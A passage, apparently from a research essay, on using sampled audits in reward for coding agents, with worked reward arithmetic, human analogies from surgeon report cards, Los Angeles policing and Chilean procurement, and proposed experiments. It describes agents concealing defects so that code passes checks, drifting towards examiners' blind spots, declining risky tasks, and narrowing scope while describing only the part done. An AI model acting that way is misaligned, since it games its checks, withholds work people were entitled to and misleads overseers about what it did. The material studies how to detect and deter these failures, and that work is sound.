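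Their analysis suggests that audits should start early, because part of the pressure towards cheating grows with the share of accepted answers that are already cheats. In a simulation without audits, correctness rose throughout when that share started at 10%, rose and then fell when it started at 30%, and fell from the outset when it started at 50%. A team that waits until concealed defects are common would need a stronger correction to reverse the trend.

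### From small models to merged changes

These experiments show that a sampled penalty can work, but their conditions were much easier than in a real software project. The strong checks were programs that returned the correct result almost immediately. Targeted audits in LeetCode needed about 1,350 of these checks per run. If each check were a deep audit lasting half a working day, the audits for one run would take about 5,400 hours.

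Some of that work is avoidable, because attempts at the same task often share mistakes. *TestJack* keeps any test that exposes a fault in one attempt and runs it on the others, since finding a good test takes far more work than running it again. This suits group audits well, but it can't help with a change that has no other attempts to compare.

Delay is a bigger problem. In the experiments, the strong check finished before the model's next update, so neither paper tested the effect of delay. On Cursor's five-hour cycle, even a two-day audit would finish about ten versions later, and newer forms of concealment would go unpenalised until their own audits finished.

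Most merged changes also have no group of attempts, so a team would have to compare them with past changes. Most past changes score well, so a caught defect would fall below the average even with an ordinary failing score. But without a group, the team would have no passes to count, and no simple way to find the changes where the agent gains most from concealment. The team could ask the agent for several extra attempts in a sandbox, run the ordinary tests on them, and audit the merged change if few attempts pass, though nobody seems to have tried this.

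Real examiners also make mistakes. In the earlier group where every pass is a cheat, with every attempt audited and a penalty of −2.5, a cheat scores 3.5 − 6*s* on average if examiners recognise a fraction *s* of the cheats. This is below the failing score of 0.5 only if they recognise more than half. A correct attempt that examiners wrongly flag scores −2.5, which is less than code that fails.

Reliable verdicts on code take a lot of work. To find faulty tasks in a coding benchmark, OpenAI had an agent repeat its deeper audits several times. A researcher then reviewed the summaries and made the final judgement. In parallel, five engineers reviewed each task flagged as suspect. Few teams could do this for a fifth of their merged changes.

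### Blind spots

The calculation above assumes that examiners miss cheats at random. If they always miss the same kind, the audits can make that kind more common. Suppose an agent cheats in four of 16 attempts and fails in the rest. In two of the four, it hides a fault in an error handler, which the examiners always check. In the other two, it hides one in a configuration file, which they never open.

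| | Advantage without audits | Advantage with audits |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in the error handler | +2.25 | −3.00 |
| Fault in the configuration file | +2.25 | +3.00 |
| Honest failure | −0.75 | 0 |

The audits increase the push towards faults in configuration files by a third. Penalizing the other cheats lowers the group's average reward, so undetected cheats score higher relative to it. Dividing by the standard deviation reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Without that division, a harsher penalty makes the effect worse because it lowers the average further.

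Li and colleagues assumed a reliable strong check whose errors did not depend on the model. They warn that a check with blind spots would push the model towards those blind spots, as happened with monitors of models' reasoning. Moya and colleagues' theory has a similar limit, since its guarantee doesn't cover answers that have no chance of an audit.

A good defence is to keep one method of examination out of the reward. For example, a separate team could check a few random changes each month using its own tests, and never pass the results to training. If the team keeps finding defects at the same rate while the ordinary audits find fewer, the defects have probably moved to places the ordinary audits miss. The separate check will have blind spots too, but training won't have pushed the agent towards them directly. The check begins to lose this advantage once its results affect the reward or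 someone uses them to choose between versions of the agent.

### An experiment that would settle it

Neither paper tested late, imperfect audits of single changes by a coding agent. A convincing experiment would start with long tasks whose full requirements the experimenters can check automatically. *SpecBench* (2026) could provide such tasks. It lets agents see tests of individual features, such as three separate database commands, but hides tests that combine those features as a user would. An agent can therefore pass every visible test and still leave defects.

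The experimenters would train copies of one agent on these tasks and keep a single attempt at each. They would use some of the hidden tests as audits, varying the share of changes audited from none to all. Some groups would receive the audit results immediately, and others after 10 or 100 updates. The audits would have a deliberate blind spot, such as ignoring configuration files. The experimenters would then use a final set of tests, never used in the reward, to count the remaining defects inside and outside the blind spot.

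An experiment could separate deterrence from reinforcement by telling some copies of the agent the true audit rate at the start of each task and varying that rate between tasks. The other copies would face the same audits without being told the rate. If the informed copies learned to conceal less when the stated rate was high, they would be responding to the odds of being caught, as Becker's offender does. If both groups behaved alike, only the penalties would matter, and there would be no reason to announce audits.

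If defects that the audits can detect fell while defects in the blind spot rose by as much, that would show that the penalty had only moved them. A fall in total defects, even with late verdicts and a modest audit rate, would be strong evidence for sampled penalties on merged code. The runs would have to be long, because in the LeetCode run with the harsh penalty and the 10% budget, cheating stayed low for about 15 steps before it returned.

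## Does closer checking make agents avoid risky work?

Audits could teach an agent to avoid risky work, because some of the defects that examiners find are honest mistakes, and these lower the agent's reward too. Supporters of closer checking argue that it rewards careful work, because carelessness is more likely to be noticed and penalized. Critics argue that it raises the expected penalty for every ambitious change, including honest ones, so the agent sticks to minor changes such as spelling corrections.

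The running example supports both arguments. Without audits, a careful risky change made openly earns 0.50, and a careless version with twice the chance of a defect earns 0. Auditing 30% of changes lowers these to 0.38 and −0.24, so the advantage of being careful grows from 0.50 to 0.62. The safe change still earns 1.00, so its lead over the careful risky change also grows from 0.50 to 0.62. (The two gaps are equal only because carelessness in this example adds as many defects as the risky job itself.) Audits will therefore make an agent more careful if it has to do the risky job, and more inclined to avoid that job if it can do something else.

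### Work that an audit cannot sample

An audit of merged changes doesn't cover tasks that the agent declined or put off, however thorough the examiner is. Avoiding risky tasks even improves the audit's results. Suppose the currency shop sends the agent 100 requests, 40 of them risky, and a fifth of the risky changes have a defect. If the agent does all the work, there are 8 defects in 100 merged changes. If it declines 30 of the risky requests, there are 2 defects in 70 changes. The defect rate falls from 8% to under 3%, although the agent's code is no better.

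As with spot checks, the fix is to sample from every task the agent received, so the record has to start with the request instead of the merge. The system that assigns tasks logs what each person asked for and whether the agent did all of it, did part of it, postponed it or refused. Reviewers then judge whether the agent's decision was sound.

Reduced scope is the easiest kind of avoidance to miss. If the shop asks the agent to move all voucher refunds to a new provider and it moves only full refunds, the merged change may pass a deep audit. Reviewers have to compare the change with the original request, because the agent wrote the pull request's description and may have described only the part it did.

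Deferrals need a deadline, or an agent that keeps asking questions will never count as having declined. The log could record a task as declined after five working days without an edit, unless the person who requested it hasn't yet answered the agent's questions.

When reviewers can't tell whether a refusal was justified, the team can give the task to a person or another agent. One success proves little, since a risky job often goes well by luck. But if 45 of 50 declined tasks turn out to be manageable, the agent is declining too many.

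### Surgeons and healthier patients

Heart surgery shows that a record of completed work can mislead. In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for bypass patients, adjusted for how ill the patients were. It later added figures for individual surgeons, and Pennsylvania began publishing similar report cards in November 1992. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) compared elderly patients in these two states with those in the rest of the country between 1987 and 1994.

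With the report cards, deaths within a year among patients who had the operation fell by about one percentage point relative to other states. Earlier studies had credited similar results to better care. Dranove and colleagues also followed about 1.77 million people admitted with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. Surgeons can usually choose whom to operate on, but they had no such control over who was in this group.

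In this wider group, the chance of having bypass surgery within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13%. The entire increase was among people who had not been in hospital the year before. Among sicker patients, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, from 9.4%, and in one version of the analysis the death rate rose too.

Adjusting for illness should have protected surgeons who took difficult cases, but a surgeon can know things about a patient that aren't in the database. A team that adjusts an agent's score for difficulty using only file and line counts has the same problem if the agent has read the code.

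One good effect of the report cards on selection was that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals. Similarly, it may not matter if one agent avoids migrations, as long as a better one does them. The study covered at most the first four years of the report cards, so it can't rule out later improvements in care.

### Police officers who stopped making arrests

In 1998, after a corruption scandal, the Los Angeles Police Department began investigating every complaint against an officer. Complaints rose from 2,712 in 1997 to 6,965 in 1998. Officers could not be promoted or transferred while a complaint was open, and investigations took almost nine months on average in 1999.

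Prendergast (2021), in *Drive and Wave*, found that arrests per reported crime fell by 40% between 1998 and 2002. The title is what police officers called driving past trouble without getting out of the car. In November 2002, the department let commanders dismiss complaints they considered frivolous. By 2006, the arrest rate had returned to its 1998 level.

The county sheriff's department is a good comparison because it had no such reform. Its arrest rate varied by no more than 4%, and changed little even at nine stations surrounded by areas policed by the city force. A stricter, station-by-station comparison of serious crimes still shows a large fall in the city, between 12% and 26% depending on how the analysis weights each crime. Arrests for violent crime fell about as much as the rest, so officers weren't just skipping trivial cases.

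Some of the lost arrests may have been bad ones. When the department relaxed its checks, officers' recorded use of force per serious crime rose by about 35%. But homicides in the department's area also rose by 49% between 1998 and 2002, while the sheriff's area saw no change. That comparison is less certain because the two areas had different earlier trends.

Prendergast's explanation is that the reform gave more power to suspects, who benefit when an officer does nothing, and hardly any to victims, who rarely know whether an officer tried. In early 2005, only 9 of 71 upheld complaints about neglect of duty concerned a failure to investigate properly. In his model, an officer who means to stay within the law acts only if

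gain from acting − effort ≥ expected penalty for acting honestly − expected penalty for doing nothing

Police officers who act honestly still risk punishment, because encounters get out of hand and investigators make mistakes. In a 1999 survey, 80% of officers said they feared punishment for an honest mistake. They faced almost no penalty for doing nothing. Prendergast suggests randomly checking unsolved cases, which is much like sampling the tasks an agent declined.

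### Officials who stopped holding auctions

Public purchasing officials in Chile avoided scrutiny without doing less work. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2023) studied audits in 2011 and 2012, when the national comptroller used a secret score to help choose which public bodies to audit. Bodies just above a cutoff were more likely to be audited than very similar bodies just below it, so comparing the two groups shows the effect of an audit.

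Audited bodies later held fewer auctions and bought more from suppliers they picked themselves, although the government had been promoting auctions. They cited emergencies to justify more than half of this shift. Their total spending did not fall and they bought the same kinds of products, but fewer suppliers competed and more contracts went to firms that had sold to the same body before.

The reason is that the auditors' checklist had 53 possible checks for auctions and between four and seven for direct purchases. In a separate set of audits covering 105 contracts, auctions went through more than twice as many checks as comparable direct purchases, and auditors found twice as many infractions in them. An official who was equally careful at every step would therefore look worse for choosing an auction, the more open procedure.

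The same could easily happen with code. A migration done in documented stages, with tests and a plan for undoing it, gives an examiner far more to criticise than one hurried edit. If the agent is penalised for every flaw, training will favour the hurried edit. Gerardino and colleagues suggest checking the same number of steps in both procedures, auditing the simpler one more often, or reducing penalties for minor slips in the longer one. For a coding agent, the simplest version is to penalise harm to users rather than every flaw on a checklist.

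### Closer checking without withdrawal

Police in Chicago responded differently. Prendergast notes that their union sent officers memos warning them what complaints could do to their careers. In *The Effect of Police Oversight on Crime and Allegations of Misconduct*, Ba and Rivera (2019) compared how officers responded to this kind of internal accountability and to a major scandal. According to a later version in Rivera's (2023) thesis, reported misconduct decreased under internal accountability, while crime and officer activity were unaffected. After the scandal, officers made fewer stops and used less force, and crime rose without an equivalent increase in arrests.

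This is evidence that the prospect of a penalty can reduce misconduct without reducing work. It is limited because a memo is a warning, not an audit, and complaints capture only reported misconduct. Ba and Rivera attribute the rise in crime after the scandal partly to changes in civilians' behaviour, so a study of checks introduced after a scandal could attribute too much of the change to the checks. Los Angeles also introduced its checks after a scandal, but arrests rose when it relaxed them, without publicity, to clear a backlog. The scandal alone can't easily explain that result.

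*Strengthening Police Oversight* (2022) comes closer to a randomised test of strictness, because Chicago assigned complaints to supervising investigators almost at random. Some supervisors were more likely than others to obtain the sworn statements needed to open an investigation. Officers whose cases went to a stricter supervisor received fewer complaints over the next three months. Before a scandal they also made more arrests, but this effect reversed after the scandal.

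Penalties for confirmed misconduct also seem to work without making officers avoid active police work. The Invisible Institute's *Academic work citing CPDP* summarises a study by Rozema and Schanzenbach, who found that an upheld allegation reduced a Chicago officer's later misconduct, with no evidence that the officer had moved to desk duty or withdrawn from policing.

A steady workload is reassuring only if misconduct also falls. Mikdash (2023) found that internal oversight reduced neither police officers' effort nor their use of force. A falling workload can also be harmless. Campbell (2025), in *What Does Federal Oversight Do to Policing and Public Safety?*, found that Seattle officers made significantly fewer stops after a federal investigation began in 2011, with no detectable effect on public safety, suggesting that the stops they gave up had prevented little crime.

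The Chicago studies suggest that checking alone did not cause the withdrawal in Los Angeles. There, an unproven complaint could hold up an officer's career for months, and an officer who ignored a crime faced almost no risk. Both are faults in how the penalties were designed, and a team training an agent can avoid them.

### From careers to rewards

The human studies may overstate the danger in one respect. A model has no promotion to lose and hears no rumours about punished colleagues, so it should not avoid risky work for fear of punishments that never come.

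But people also have reasons beyond their scores to do difficult work. A surgeon wants the patient to live, and in Prendergast's model officers benefit privately from making an arrest. A coding agent keeps some habits from earlier training, but if the new reward favours easier work, nothing in that reward maintains them. Composer's editing rate fell sharply once avoiding risky edits scored better, although a flaw in the reward caused the drop, not closer checking. Agents will probably avoid risky work when avoidance earns more, as people did, but we can't predict how strongly from the human percentages.

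Developers can also reward agents directly for taking on valuable work, which is harder for police chiefs to do with officers. Prendergast estimates that a Los Angeles street officer arrests only five or six people a year for serious crimes, too few to judge the officer by, and warns that rewarding arrests could encourage false ones. An agent may handle thousands of tasks, so a team can measure how much valuable work it takes on.

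### The combined remedy

The remedies work better together. Suppose the valuable risky change earns a credit of 2, examiners audit 30% of changes and find 80% of the defects in them, and concealment found by an audit costs an extra 3. The rewards are

open: 2 − 5 × 0.2 × 0.62 = 1.38

concealed: 2 − 5 × 0.3 × 0.316 − 3 × 0.072 = 1.31

The safe change still earns 1.00, so the open risky change now earns the most. This doesn't leave much room for error.

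| Credit of 2 for the risky change | Risky, done openly | Risky, concealed | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 1.50 | 1.85 | 1.00 |
| Audits of 30% | 1.38 | 1.53 | 1.00 |
| Audits of 30%, extra 3 for concealment | 1.38 | 1.31 | 1.00 |
| The same, but examiners find only 70% of concealed defects | 1.38 | 1.38 | 1.00 |
| Audits of 30%, extra 3 for concealment, ordinary penalty of 4 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 1.00 |

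If examiners find 80% of unconcealed defects but only 70% of concealed ones, an agent no longer benefits from being open. A gap that small is quite likely when defects are hidden.

The lead over the safe change is larger, but it depends on how likely the job is to produce a defect. With a credit of 2, an open risky change earns more than a safe one only if its chance of a defect is below 1 / (5 × the chance of finding a defect). That limit is 40% without audits, 32% when examiners audit 30% of changes, and 22% when they audit everything. So the critics are right that closer checking discourages some honest work, even with a credit for value. It discourages the riskiest jobs first, and some of those may be worth doing.

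The team can offset this by reducing the ordinary penalty as detection improves. Cutting it from 5 to 4 almost exactly cancels the effect of auditing 30% of changes, so the open change again earns 1.50 and the limit returns to 40%. Being careful is still worth about 0.50, the same as without audits. The advantage of openness over concealment grows from 0.07 to 0.10, because open changes bear more of the ordinary penalty than concealed ones. Openness now earns more than concealment even if examiners find only 70% of concealed defects. If the team adds audits without reducing the penalty, it penalizes its agent's honest mistakes more heavily, perhaps unintentionally.

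None of this helps if nobody recognises that a task is valuable. With a credit of only 1 and the original penalty of 5, the open change earns 0.38, so the agent does better by declining it and making a safe spelling correction, which earns 1.00. Reviewing a sample of declined tasks can remove that advantage. If reviewers check 20% of them and recognise 80% of the unjustified refusals, the agent faces a penalty on 16% of the tasks it wrongly declines. A penalty of 4 then lowers the value of switching to the safe change to 0.36, just below the 0.38 for the open change. But a penalty that large would also fall on some sound refusals, so the credit for value should be the main incentive, with the sampled refusals as a backup.

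### A trial of checking and avoidance

To settle the question, researchers would have to let agents avoid work and measure what they avoided. They should train separate copies of an agent under different checking regimes and assign tasks to the copies at random. Varying the audit rate from task to task for a single agent isn't enough, because penalties on audited tasks would also change how it handles the others.

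Each copy would receive a mix of safe and risky tasks, and could complete a task, do part of it, ask a question or decline. People would set the value of each task before the draw, and every regime would give the same credits for value. The first regime would audit no merged changes, the second 30% of them, and the third all of them. The fourth would also audit all of them but cut the defect penalty from 5 to about 2.8, so that an honest risky change earns the same on average as it does without audits. If agents took on fewer risky tasks in the third regime but not in the fourth, the expected penalty would be the cause, and a team could correct the problem by lowering the penalty. If they took on fewer in both, lowering the penalty would not be enough.

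The researchers would measure three things across all the assigned tasks, not just the merged ones:

- Task uptake is the share of risky tasks that the agent completes at the scope requested. The people judging this should not know which regime the agent came from.
- Value delivered is the total value of the tasks whose finished code works.
- Undiscovered defects are those that neither users nor audits found. A separate team would look for them in a random sample of merged changes from each regime, with equal effort and with tests that never affected the reward.

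About 290 risky tasks per regime would give the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in uptake from 80% to 70%. That assumes the tasks are independent, which they aren't if one trained copy does them all. In the LeetCode experiments, runs with the same audits and the same score for a caught cheat ended with cheating in 1% to 21% of attempts. Each regime would therefore need several separately trained copies, perhaps five, for a total of 20 training runs.

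Researchers could keep the cost of this experiment down by using old tasks in a sandbox. In place of user reports, they could run hidden tests and report some of the defects after a delay, though the tests would miss complaints that only real customers would make. They should also have someone else attempt a sample of the declined tasks. A regime under which agents took on fewer tasks could still be the best one if the declined tasks turned out to be impossible or worth little, as the lost police stops in Seattle seem to have been.
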